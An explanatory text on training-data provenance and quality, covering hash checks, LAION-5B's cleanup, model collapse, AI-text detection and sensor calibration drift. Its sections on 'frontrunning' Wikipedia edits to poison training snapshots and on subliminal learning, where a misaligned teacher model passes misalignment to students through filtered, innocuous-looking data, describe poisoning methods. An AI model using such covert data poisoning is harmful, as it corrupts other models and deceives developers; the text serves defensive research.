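A matching hash shows that the data has not changed since someone computed the hash, but the data may already have been wrong. For example, if a thermometer read two degrees high, its unaltered readings would still match their hash.

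An attacker could exploit this limit through Wikipedia. Developers train on copies of the site that its operators make twice a month. The copying program goes through the articles in a fixed order, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. An attacker could add a false statement shortly before then, which the researchers call *frontrunning*. Editors undo most vandalism quickly, but about 32% of the corrections in the study's data took more than an hour. The researchers estimate that an attacker could have got false edits into 6.5% of English articles, though limits on rapid editing and bans would lower the figure in practice. A copy with these edits would still pass a hash check, because its hash would be computed with the edits included.

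Wikipedia could prevent this by delaying the release of each copy and applying the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Carlini and colleagues estimate that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. The agencies recommend something similar and also suggest copying the articles in random order.

### The illegal images in LAION-5B

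LAION, a non-profit research organisation, built the LAION-5B dataset from 5.8 billion web addresses of images with captions. Companies used it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion. LAION filtered out suspected child abuse material before publishing the dataset, but the filters missed some.

In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported suspected child abuse images in a LAION dataset. The researchers mostly compared image hashes with databases of known abuse images, so they didn't have to view the pictures. According to 404 Media, they found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008. LAION withdrew the dataset, but anyone who already had a copy could go on using it.

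In August 2024, LAION released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of LAION-5B (LAION, 2024). It had removed 2,236 links after comparing the dataset with lists of known illegal images from child-protection organisations and the Stanford researchers. LAION had computed hashes of its images in early 2023, after Carlini and colleagues reported their attack, so it could find matches by comparing hashes without opening any illegal images. It also removed about 65 million other items that an automatic filter had rated as very likely unsafe and that had suspicious words in the text. A stricter version removed 176 million.

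LAION presents 2,236 as an upper limit on the number of links to abuse images, and argues that many of those links were already dead. The limit covers only images that its partners knew about by July 2024. Hash matching can't find an abuse image that nobody has reported, and the filters that might have found one had already failed once.

LAION's Hugging Face page for the English part of the dataset now offers the cleaned version to users who agree to share their contact details. Old copies have been harder to remove. After the new release, yjernite, in *Legal issue(s)*, asked the owner of an apparent copy of the original on Hugging Face to update or delete it. The Stanford researchers had also recommended that companies withdraw models trained on the old version where feasible. Runway, one of the companies behind Stable Diffusion, later removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face, according to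 PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). A developer can act on such a recommendation only if its records show which version of a dataset each model was trained on.

### What to do with data that nobody can trace

If a team can't find the source of its data, it can exclude the data, quarantine it, give it less weight, or restrict it to uses where faults would do little harm.

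Excluding data from unknown sources is the safest choice, and the right one when the model will give medical advice or the team must prove its right to use all its data. For web-crawled data, the agencies recommend that organisations without the resources to check it avoid using it until better systems for establishing trust exist. The drawback of exclusion is losing good data, which matters most when the model has little else to learn from.

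Quarantine means keeping the data in separate storage, with a hash and a note of when and how it arrived, and not training on it until someone has traced or tested it. The team might ask the supplier for written certification, which the agencies advise buyers to consider, or compare a sample with a source it trusts. For web data, the agencies suggest accepting a picture and caption only if the same pair appears on many websites. This makes an attack harder, because the attacker would have to control many sites. The repetition is weaker evidence that the caption is true, since websites copy one another's mistakes.

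Giving the data less weight means that each example counts for less in the loss. If a share ε of the data has no known source and each of its examples counts w times as much as an ordinary one, its effective share is

wε / (1 − ε + wε)

If 20% of the data is untraceable and each untraceable example gets a quarter of the normal weight, those examples make up about 6% of the total weight. If all the untraceable readings came from a thermometer that reads two degrees high, the error in the one-parameter temperature model would fall from 0.4 °C to about 0.12 °C. Down-weighting works for faults that good data contradicts. It is unlikely to be enough for a backdoor, because the good data has no examples of the trigger.

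The last option is to use the data only for purposes where mistakes do little harm, such as a prototype or a model that suggests tags for a person to approve. Untraceable data shouldn't go into the test set, since a fault there would distort every later decision about the model. Giving the data a lower weight or limiting it to harmless uses doesn't provide a licence, so the team still needs to consider the legal risk.

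Whichever of these the team chooses, it should record which items are untraceable so that, if a problem turns up later, it can find them all and retrain without them.

### Legal duties in the EU and California

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they used for training. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaches since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

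A second set of duties covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software for hiring or credit decisions. Providers must have suitable practices for managing their training, validation and test data, including examining how they collected it and where it came from. Regulation 2026/1744, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The rules for general-purpose models stayed on their original timetable (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

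California's Assembly Bill 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data on their website. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the datasets, when the developer collected the data, whether they bought or licensed it, and whether it includes personal information or copyrighted material. It must also cover any use of synthetic data and any cleaning or processing. The law applies to systems made available to Californians, paid or free, that were released or substantially modified since the start of 2022. Fine-tuning can count as a substantial modification, so the law may apply to a company that only adapts someone else's model.

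Because both laws call for summaries, a buyer can't tell from the published documents which website supplied a particular photograph. The buyer would have to ask for the developer's own records.

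## Text written by other AI models

Other AI models probably wrote much of the text whose source is unknown. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan et al., 2026) found that about 24% of crawlable web pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited. These pages are seldom labeled, so developers collect them as if people had written them. Even if a reviewer finds nothing wrong with the pages, they can harm a model trained on them, because machine-written text tends to leave out rare things and can carry habits of the model that produced it.

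### How model collapse happens

*Model collapse* is the decline of models that learn from the output of earlier models. Chance in sampling can be enough to start it. Suppose a collection has 1,000 sentences about birds, and one of them mentions the hoopoe. A model that learns the collection perfectly will mention the hoopoe in one sentence out of 1,000, on average. If it writes 1,000 new sentences, the chance that none of them mentions the hoopoe is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A second model trained only on those sentences could then never learn of the bird, and neither could any later model trained only on the output of the one before it. If the hoopoe is still mentioned after the first round, there is a similar chance of losing it in the next. The chance that it has disappeared reaches about 73% after five generations and 84% after ten.

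*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes two other sources of error. A model may be too simple to represent its data, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks, and the training procedure is imperfect. Each generation is trained on output that includes the previous one's mistakes, so the errors compound. In the simplest mathematical version, where sampling is the only source of error, the process always ends with a model that can produce only one output.

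"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" describes an experiment with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. The model was fine-tuned on Wikipedia text and then wrote a continuation for every passage in its training set, which gave an artificial dataset of the same size. The next model was fine-tuned on that dataset, and the process was repeated for nine generations. The first model had a perplexity of 34 on real test text (perplexity is a form of the loss, so lower is better). Training on generated text raised perplexity by 20 to 28 points. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The damage was minor when a random 10% of the original data was kept in every generation.

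Their text-generation method probably sped up the loss because it searched for highly probable continuations, which favoured common phrases. A larger objection is that developers don't throw away their real data each time they train a model.

### Adding to real data instead of replacing it

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on a collection of children's stories. They had each model write a new collection of the same size, then trained the next model either on the new stories alone or on all the stories so far. The loss on test stories rose with each generation when new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when they were added to the old ones. Dataset size alone doesn't explain the difference, because models trained on an equally large but entirely AI-written collection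 still got worse, though more slowly.

The one-parameter temperature model shows why accumulation helps. The first generation averages N real readings with scatter σ, so its expected squared error is σ²/N. It then produces N artificial readings, scattered in the same way around its own estimate. If the second generation averages only these, it inherits the first error and adds another of the same size, and after n generations the squared error is nσ²/N. If it averages all 2N readings instead, the new error counts for only half as much, and its square for a quarter. The third generation adds a ninth, and the total is

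(σ²/N) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …)

which never exceeds 1.65σ²/N. With 100 readings and a scatter of 2 °C, the typical error starts at 0.2 °C. After ten generations it is 0.63 °C if the readings are replaced, but with accumulation it stays below 0.26 °C however many generations follow, even though real readings make up a shrinking share of the data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that linear regression behaves in this way.

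Accumulation didn't protect everything. In a model that generates faces, the error still crept up, and the faces lost small details such as glasses.

In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) reached a more pessimistic conclusion about a different question, which was what happens when the share of artificial data stays fixed at p while the whole dataset grows. In their regression model, the error falls only to a floor proportional to p² times the squared mismatch between artificial and real data. This is the systematic term (εb)² from the faulty thermometer example. They report that as little as 1% artificial data can cause this "collapse", meaning that extra data stops helping. At 1%, the floor is only a ten-thousandth of the squared mismatch, so a developer might not notice it until the dataset was enormous.

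The two results are compatible, since an error can stay bounded over many generations without ever falling to zero. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers on the subject and counted eight definitions of collapse. Two teams disagreed about whether the same graph showed collapse, when an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Schaeffer, who also worked on the accumulation study, doesn't expect web data to cause a catastrophic decline, but does expect models to lose rare data, by an amount nobody can yet predict.

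Researchers still disagree about how well accumulation protects against collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites an argument that it only delays the decline, so each generation may need fresh real data. The survey *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) says that even a small proportion of artificial data can cause collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) compares a model with one trained on the same amount of real data, which is a stricter test than asking whether the error grows forever. Nobody defends full replacement, which failed in all three kinds of task in *Collapse or Thrive*.

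A team that keeps its real data is therefore unlikely to see sudden failure, and the gradual loss of rare cases matters more. An average score would barely change when a rare case like the hoopoe goes missing, so the team needs a separate test set of rare cases written by people.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Collapse concerns what generated text leaves out, but generated text can also pass on behavioural traits that no reader can find in it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) call this *subliminal learning* in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They first reported the effect in 2025.

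Researchers instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls, and then had this "teacher" continue lists of numbers. They collected 30,000 answers, removed any that contained anything other than correctly formatted numbers, and picked 10,000 of the rest at random. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano, the "student", on those answers. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Students trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction showed no such change.

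Harmful traits also passed from teacher to student. Cloud and colleagues used GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure code as a misaligned teacher, and removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output. The student gave misaligned answers to about 10% of neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. The researchers repeated the test with worked solutions to school maths problems, a more realistic kind of training data. They discarded every solution that had a wrong answer or that another model rated as at all suspicious, which removed 56% of the teacher's output. The student still gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time.

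A trait passed reliably only when teacher and student came from the same base model. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share a starting point, also passed traits to each other. This suggests that the signal isn't a hidden meaning in the numbers, because any model could have picked that up. Showing a model the lists in its prompt, without training on them, had no effect.

Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. Suppose that learning the trait moves the teacher's parameters by a small step Δ. On any input, however unrelated, its output then changes by about JΔ, where J records how the output responds to each parameter. The student starts from the same parameters, so its output differs from the teacher's by that amount, and a training step that shrinks the squared difference moves it in the direction JᵀJΔ. To see whether this points the same way as the teacher's step, multiply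 the two together:

Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's step and almost always moves partly in the same direction. The argument fails if the student has different starting parameters, because its J is then different. The proof covers one small step in which the student copies the teacher's numerical outputs. Fine-tuning on sampled text takes thousands of steps and gives the student less information, so the proof makes the effect plausible but doesn't predict its size.

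Later work has shown that the effect is fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied openly available models fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged. Transfer was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when all the parameters were fine-tuned. It also depended on the *system prompt*, the instruction at the start of a conversation. A student trained to share its teacher's liking for wolves named them 50% of the time under the system prompt used in training and 13% with none, compared with 9% before training. OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't tell whether the GPT results depend on LoRA.

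Other follow-ups looked for the signal that carries a trait. A teacher's trait shows at the few points where teachers with different traits would choose different next tokens. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found that, in a typical sequence, five tokens carried about 70% of the difference in probability caused by the trait. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), the traits that failed to transfer were those that researchers also couldn't induce by adding a signal to the model's internal activity. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) widened the range of data known to carry traits, reporting transfer in eight new tasks with large differences between traits. In text summarisation, a liking for whales transferred almost every time and a liking for giraffes never did. The paper also presents a method that finds and blocks the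 transfer without harming performance on the task.

Reading the content alone can't show that this kind of data is safe. Cloud and colleagues read the most common outputs themselves and asked another model to look for the trait, but neither method detected it reliably. The risk is highest when a team fine-tunes a model on output from an earlier version of the same model. It is probably much lower for ordinary web text, which comes from many models and writers.

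### How much of the web is machine-written

Visokay and colleagues based their estimate on 5.1 million pages that Common Crawl captured between 2019 and 2026. They corrected it for detector errors, using pages from before 2022 to learn how often each detector wrongly flags human writing. The principle is simple. If a detector catches a share s of machine-written pages and wrongly flags a share f of human ones, and it flags a share r of all pages, the true share is

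(r − f) / (s − f)

A detector that catches 90%, wrongly flags 2% and flags 23% of pages would therefore imply a true share of about 24%.

The share of web pages that AI models wrote or edited rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It was 11.6% on the best-connected sites, such as those of Wikimedia and the European Union, and 27.5% on the least connected, which include small business sites and personal pages. A page counts even if a model only edited it, so less than 24% of the words on the web may be machine-written.

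Estimates of how much text is AI-written vary widely between kinds of site, so a team should measure its own sources. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025 that detected AI use in about 9%. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) collects earlier estimates, which range from over 5% of new English Wikipedia articles to roughly 40% of news contributions on Medium and Quora.

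### How reliable detectors are

Detectors of AI-written text have become much better at handling English. In 2023, seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 essays by non-native English speakers as AI-written. Schnell (2026) cites this experiment in *Who Wrote This?* but cautions that it may not apply to current systems. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), the best general-purpose language models matched specially trained detectors and wrongly flagged almost none of 9,687 human-written English documents.

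Free detectors, and detectors used on other languages, can be less reliable. One public detector flagged 81.4% of human-written passages in Kazakh as AI-written, according to *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026). Several open detectors also become unreliable when someone slightly alters the characters in a human text, as *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) shows. Errors like these are systematic. If a filter mistakes the writing of one language or group for machine text, it will remove that writing, and a model trained on the remaining data will know less about that language or group.

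Definitions of machine-written text also vary. One benchmark in *Frontier models need only one text* includes human text in which a model changed a median of 2% of the words, whereas Pangram, a commercial detector, labels text "AI-assisted" only above a certain amount of editing.

The chance that a flagged document is machine-written also depends on how much of the collection is machine-written. If a detector catches 90% of machine-written documents and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, about 3% of the documents it flags are human-written in a collection that is 24% machine-written. In an old archive that is 1% machine-written, more than half of the flagged documents are human-written, so the filter would mostly remove good data.

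### Recording, capping and keeping human text

A team that generates or buys model-written text should add the generating model's name and version, its base model, the system prompt and the date to the provenance record. If the team is about to fine-tune the same base model, reading the data isn't enough to check it. The team can have an unmodified copy of the model answer the same prompts, fine-tune a matched control on those answers, and compare the control with the model trained on the original data, using unrelated questions. Following Nief and colleagues, it should run the comparison under the system prompt used in training and under others.

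The best evidence for capping the share of model-written text comes from *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025), a study of more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters. At the larger data sizes, models trained on one-third model-rewritten web text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary web text alone. The share mattered more for textbooks that a model wrote from scratch, where one-third eventually beat ordinary web text but two-thirds did worse than it. About 30% is therefore a reasonable starting cap for rewritten text, though the experiments covered only one generation of training.

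Any cap on machine-written text should count what is already in the crawl. If 24% of the web text is machine-written and rewritten text makes up one-third of the final mix, about 49% of the mix is machine-written, assuming pages of similar length. Limiting the share from any one generating model also helps, since *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, cites evidence that relying on a few artificial sources makes a model more fragile. Ordinary quality filters won't enforce the cap. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) found that they let through even some of the nonsense that websites deliberately serve to crawlers.

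Finally, the team should keep collections of human writing with reliable dates, and never overwrite them. Text captured before late 2022 is the safest, because the web then contained little chatbot writing. Shumailov and colleagues expected developers who already had such crawls to have an advantage, and Schaeffer and colleagues note that the leading companies have them. These archives don't cover recent events, so the team still needs new material, preferably from sources that can show who wrote it. The team can use part of the dated human text for the test set of rare cases.

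## Checking whether measurements were calibrated

A provenance record can show which thermometer produced a reading and when, but not whether the thermometer was accurate. To find that out, someone has to *calibrate* it by comparing it with a reference of known value and working out a correction for any difference. Datasets often contain readings from dozens of devices with no sign that anyone calibrated them. A model trained on such readings can look accurate for years and then fail when an engineer installs a better sensor.

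### Gain, offset and drift

Engineers commonly describe a faulty reading with a short formula:

reading = gain × true value + offset + drift + noise

A perfect sensor has a gain of 1 and zero offset, drift and noise. Gain, offset and drift are the bathroom scale's three faults from earlier, and noise is random scatter. Ni counts a change in either gain or offset as drift, so the single drift term covers only the simplest case.

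Suppose a thermometer on a machine that becomes dangerous at 80 °C has a gain of 1.05 and an offset of −1. At 80 °C it reads 1.05 × 80 − 1 = 83. At 20 °C it reads 20, so a technician who checks it at room temperature will find nothing wrong. Finding both the gain and the offset takes two reference points. In melting ice the thermometer reads −1, which is the offset. In boiling water it reads 104, a rise of 105 degrees where the true rise is 100, so the gain is 1.05. The true temperature is then (reading + 1) / 1.05.

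In a real sensor, one cause can produce several faults at once. *Sensing the Unknowns* (Attarha and Förster, 2024) describes the usual causes of faults in three kinds of cheap air sensor. A carbon dioxide sensor measures how much infrared light the gas absorbs, so an ageing lamp can change its gain, its offset or both. Dust or oil in the plastic film of a humidity sensor takes up space that water would fill. A temperature sensor can warm itself with its own current. The paper includes readings from a worn humidity sensor that no single fault describes.

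Gas sensors made from heated metal oxides are even harder to calibrate. *A Comprehensive Review of Algorithms for Drift Compensation* (2026) attributes their drift to changes in the grain of the oxide film, permanent contamination by sulphur or silicone vapours, and humidity that varies by the hour and the season. These causes act together, and sensors in the same device can drift at different rates and in different directions, so the gain-and-offset formula is only an approximation.

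### A better sensor can break the model

Suppose a company trains a model to predict breakdowns from the faulty thermometer's log. Machines break down when the true temperature passes 80 °C, but the thermometer reads 83 °C at that point, so the model learns 83 °C as the threshold. The model can predict breakdowns well without the true temperature because a given reading always corresponds to the same true temperature.

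Then the thermometer breaks and an engineer replaces it with an accurate one. A machine at 81 °C now shows as 81, which is below the model's threshold. The model misses every case between 80 and 83 °C, even though it hasn't changed and the new sensor is better.

Drift can cause the same failure even if the thermometer is never replaced. If the old thermometer's offset rises by 0.1 °C a month, after 21 months it reads 83 °C when the machine is at 78 °C, and the alarm goes off too early. If the offset falls instead, the alarm comes too late. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, gives two less obvious causes of such shifts, dirt on a sensor and updates to its software.

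The labels may contain the error too. If staff marked a record "overheated" whenever the reading passed 80 °C, they were really marking temperatures above about 77 °C. Correcting the readings without redoing the labels would leave that mistake in the data.

### Pooling sites whose sensors differ

Combining data from several sites can cause a different failure, in which the model uses a calibration error to identify the site. Say a company pools 1,000 pump records from each of two factories. At factory A, the thermometers read 3 °C high and the pumps are old, and 300 of the records end in a breakdown. At factory B, the thermometers are accurate and 20 of the records end in a breakdown. A pump at rest in a 20 °C room reads 23 °C at A and 20 °C at B. Training can lower the loss quickly by using that difference, since a resting reading of 23 °C indicates factory A, where pumps are 15 times as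 likely to break down.

A model that had learned only this would have learned nothing about pumps. Yet it would rank a randomly chosen failed pump as riskier than a randomly chosen healthy one about 76% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 50% for guessing. Within either factory, its rankings would be no better than chance. If factory A then fitted correct thermometers, the model would rate all of factory A's pumps as safe as factory B's.

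A similar problem affected a well-known dataset published in 2013, but there the model could recognise the date instead of the site. The dataset has 18,000 recordings of ten gases that researchers released into a wind tunnel in front of 72 metal oxide sensors over 16 months. Each recording starts 20 seconds before the gas is released. *Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations* (Dennler, Rastogi and colleagues, 2021) used the recording times in the file names to show that the experimenters had recorded the gases in separate blocks, often weeks apart. The sensors drifted between blocks, so their readings before the release showed roughly when the recording was made, and therefore which gas was coming. A simple classifier given only the first tenth of a second of each recording identified the gas correctly 94.3% of the time.

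The standard remedy is to subtract the starting value from each recording, which removes a constant offset. After this correction, accuracy in the first tenth of a second fell to chance, but within five seconds it was clearly above chance again, although there was still no gas in the tunnel. The sensors also drifted a little during each recording, in a way that depended on the date.

To reduce the effect of drift, Dennler and colleagues then kept only three gases recorded close together in time, dropped the sensor that drifted most and switched to a steadier sensor board. After they subtracted the starting value, classification accuracy stayed near the chance level of 33% until the gas was released, then rose to slightly above 60%. The same kind of classifier had reached 100% on the full dataset. The drop may overstate the effect of drift, because the steadier board stood off to one side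 and was probably exposed to less gas. They still conclude that the 17 publications that had used the data to compare gas classifiers very likely report accuracies that are too high.

Researchers still use these recordings. *A Universal and Robust Framework for Multiple Gas Recognition* (2025) uses them to test a method for coping with drift, and counts distance from the gas source as a form of drift. A sensor four metres away responds more weakly because less gas reaches it, which is a different problem from a change in the sensor's calibration.

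### Errors that depend on what the sensor measures

Some instruments have errors that no single offset can correct. A pulse oximeter, the clip that estimates blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, tends to read too high more often on people with darker skin, because pigment also absorbs light. If a hospital trains a warning model on oximeter readings alone, the model will tend to miss low oxygen more often in those patients. If the labels, which the hospital treats as the right answers, come from laboratory blood tests, an audit can compare the model's misses across skin tones. If the labels come from the oximeter itself, they contain the same error as the inputs, and the model will appear to be right.

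Cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) need a geometric calibration, a record of where each sensor sits on the vehicle and which way it points. If a camera's recorded angle is off by one degree, an object 50 metres away is placed about 0.9 metres to one side, which is enough to put a pedestrian's laser points on the wall next to them. If every car in the dataset has the same error, a network can learn the shift and then misplace objects on a car with correctly aligned sensors.

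### Three years of gas-sensor drift

The best-studied measurements of drift come from Vergara, Vembu and colleagues (2012), in *Chemical gas sensor drift compensation using classifier ensembles*. They repeatedly exposed the same 16 metal oxide sensors to six gases over three years under tightly controlled conditions. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Gas Sensor Array Drift Dataset* (2012) contains the 13,910 measurements, sorted by date into ten batches.

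The repository also gives the accuracy of a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, when the training and test data come from the same batch. For the first nine batches, accuracy is between 98.9% and 100%. *Domain Adaptation Extreme Learning Machines for Drift Compensation in E-nose Systems* (2015) reports how well the same type of classifier does on later batches when trained only on the first, from months 1 and 2. It also tests a method that adapts the classifier to each later batch using 50 labelled measurements from that batch.

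| Batch | Months | Correct without adapting | Correct after adapting | Share of the batch that 50 labels represent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3–10 | 74.4% | 98.0% | 4% |
| 3 | 11–13 | 61.0% | 95.3% | 3% |
| 4 | 14–15 | 50.9% | 99.3% | 31% |
| 5 | 16 | 18.3% | 99.2% | 25% |
| 6 | 17–20 | 28.3% | 97.0% | 2% |
| 7 | 21 | 28.8% | 83.1% | 1% |
| 8 | 22–23 | 20.1% | 95.3% | 17% |
| 9 | 24 and 30 | 34.3% | 100% | 11% |
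| 10 | 36 | 34.5% | 59.5% | 1% |
| Average | | 38.9% | 91.9% | |

Guessing among six gases would be right about 17% of the time, so by month 16 the unadapted classifier was almost useless. It would have scored about 99% accuracy on data from the first two months.

Adapting recovered most of the loss, but 50 labels cover a large share of some batches and a tiny share of others, and the two weakest results come from the two largest batches. One of these, batch 10, also followed a five-month gap, which *AutoML for Multi-Class Anomaly Compensation of Sensor Drift* (2025) says the experimenters left so that the sensors would become contaminated. The labels don't help unless the method gives them enough weight. An ordinary network trained on the old data and the same new labels together averaged only 57.9%.

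Not all of the fall is due to drift. The batches differ in which gases they contain (batches 3 to 5 have no toluene) and in concentration, and a classifier can do worse on a different mixture even if the sensors haven't changed. The scores also don't decline steadily. But in *Using context to make gas classifiers robust to sensor drift*, Warner, Devaraj and Miikkulainen (2020) left out toluene, trained separate networks on each batch, tested them on all the others, and found that average accuracy fell as the time between training and testing grew.

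It is less clear how far the figures apply outside a laboratory. *AutoML for Multi-Class Anomaly Compensation* calls this the only dataset that fully represents drift in a practical setting. *A Comprehensive Review* argues that it comes from one device under controlled conditions, with gases that are fairly easy to tell apart, and that researchers may by now have fitted their methods to its peculiarities. The objection seems right, since the repository describes a fully computerised laboratory. The figures show that drift alone can ruin a classifier, but they are not a sound basis for predicting how long a sensor will last in a coal mine. A newer dataset, described in *Long-term drift behavior in metal oxide gas sensor arrays* (Wörner, Eimler and Pein-Hackelbusch, 2025), has 62 sensors and includes the raw recordings, but it also comes from one device, recorded under controlled conditions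 for 12 months.

### How to check a set of measurements

A team that wants to train on two years of temperature readings from 40 greenhouse sensors should start by asking the supplier for calibration records. A useful record gives the date, the reference instrument, the readings before and after any adjustment, and the range checked. The range matters because a sensor checked between 10 and 30 °C may be well off at 45 °C. The manufacturer's data sheet gives the error to expect even from a sensor that is working properly. For example, the DHT11, a cheap sensor that Attarha and Förster used in their experiments, is accurate to within 2 °C and 5 percentage points of humidity. It isn't accurate enough for a model that has to distinguish 24 °C from 25 °C, however well it is maintained.

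The team should also ask whether the sensor's software had already adjusted the readings. Some commercial gas sensors now correct on the chip for humidity and ageing. A software update could change these corrections and cause a sudden jump in the readings even though conditions in the greenhouse stayed the same.

Next, the team can compare sensors that stood side by side. Two calibrated sensors in the same place should agree to within their stated error. If one has gain g₁ and offset o₁ and the other g₂ and o₂, a plot of the second sensor's readings against the first's is a straight line with slope g₂/g₁. If the slope is 1.05, their gains differ by 5%, but the plot doesn't show which sensor is wrong. Two thermometers from the same production run could also share a fault, so that they agree with each other and are both wrong. The team therefore needs a trusted reference instrument or, failing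 that, at least three sensors of different ages or makes.

Ni automated this idea with a program that finds a group of sensors whose readings agree and judges the rest against them. The program chose good sensors for the group, but it was poor at spotting faulty ones when it used a simple straight-line forecast of how readings should change. A fuller model of how temperature varies across place and time did much better. Faults are hard to spot because neighbouring sensors can differ for real reasons, such as one being nearer the door.

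A team can check sensors without a reference when it knows what they should read at a certain moment. Ni looked at light sensors in an office laboratory. Their lowest readings should have been the same but differed slightly, which points to small offsets. The team with the greenhouses could do this check on a cloudy night with the heating off.

The third check is to plot readings against time, with one line per device. A slow rise or fall in one device's line but not its neighbours' suggests drift. A sudden step suggests a replacement, a repair or a software update, which the team can look for in the maintenance log. A jump that lasts only a few readings is a different fault, covered in the next section. If all 40 lines rise together, the cause is probably seasonal.

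The team should also plot the labels against time and device. If all the diseased plants come from spring 2024, or from sensors 1 to 5, the model may learn the date or the device. Dennler and colleagues' test is a good way to check for this. The team trains a small model on readings that can't contain the answer, such as those from before the plants were infected, and sees whether it does better than chance. If it does, the way people collected the data has left clues to the label in the readings.

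### Correcting, discarding and keeping records

Once the team knows a device's gain and offset, it can correct the readings by running the formula backwards. If two calibrations a year apart give offsets of −1 °C and +1 °C, the simplest assumption is that the offset rose steadily, so the team would subtract 0 from a reading taken halfway through. If the whole change came on one day, that correction could be wrong by as much as 1 °C. The time plot may show whether the change was gradual or sudden.

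Ni advises against discarding miscalibrated data too readily, because it still follows real changes. In one example, three sensors measured carbon dioxide at different depths in the soil. The deepest gave implausible values for most of the period, but it registered the same sudden jump as the other two and eventually returned to normal. Discarding bad readings can also remove much of the data. Ni cites a study of the air around a redwood tree in which only 49% of the readings were fit to interpret.

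Adjusting the gain or offset cannot correct a reading that has hit the top of the sensor's range. If a thermometer reads its maximum of 50 °C, the temperature was at least 50 °C, but the exact value is lost. Such readings should be removed or kept with a note that they are minimum values.

The team should keep the original readings next to the corrected ones, with separate fields for the device, date and software version. Without a device field, nobody can correct one faulty sensor's readings in a pooled table or hold back a whole device for testing. Dates need to be recorded carefully too. The gas-sensor dataset's page dates the measurements from January 2007 to February 2011, which is 50 months, but gives the duration as 36 months. *Domain Adaptation Extreme Learning Machines* gives January 2008 as the start. The batch numbers still put the data in order, but with conflicting dates nobody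 could match it to a maintenance log.

A dataset can keep the device as a field without giving that field to the model. A model that receives the factory's name can learn to associate factory A with problems even more easily than it could from the thermometer readings, and the field won't help it with a device that wasn't in the training data.

### Correction or tolerance

Correcting sensor readings requires a reference, which can be hard to arrange once the sensors are in use. Dong, Li and Yajima (2026) note in *Sensor Drift Compensation via Olfactory system and Reservoir Computing* that recalibrating with labelled samples reliably restores performance but severely constrains real installations. For gas sensors, a skilled operator has to prepare known samples under controlled conditions. The alternative is to train the model on many different sensor errors, real or simulated, so that it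 works despite them.

Adding random offsets to the training data can't teach a model to correct for a lone thermometer's calibration error. Suppose the team adds an offset of up to 3 °C either way to each training record. A reading of 81 could then come from any true temperature between 78 and 84, and nothing else in the input narrows it down. To catch every machine at 80 °C, the alarm has to go off at a reading of 77, which is a true temperature of 74 on a thermometer that reads 3 °C high. Tolerating the error therefore means accepting false alarms, whereas correcting the thermometer would not reduce accuracy.

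It works much better if the input contains clues to the sensor's state. One approach is to use features that the fault doesn't affect. The change between two readings, for instance, is the same whatever the offset. Subtracting the average of a stretch of readings and dividing by its standard deviation removes both faults, because

(reading − average reading) / standard deviation of readings

gives the same result for any constant offset and any positive gain. Unfortunately it also removes the absolute level, which is exactly what the overheating alarm depends on.

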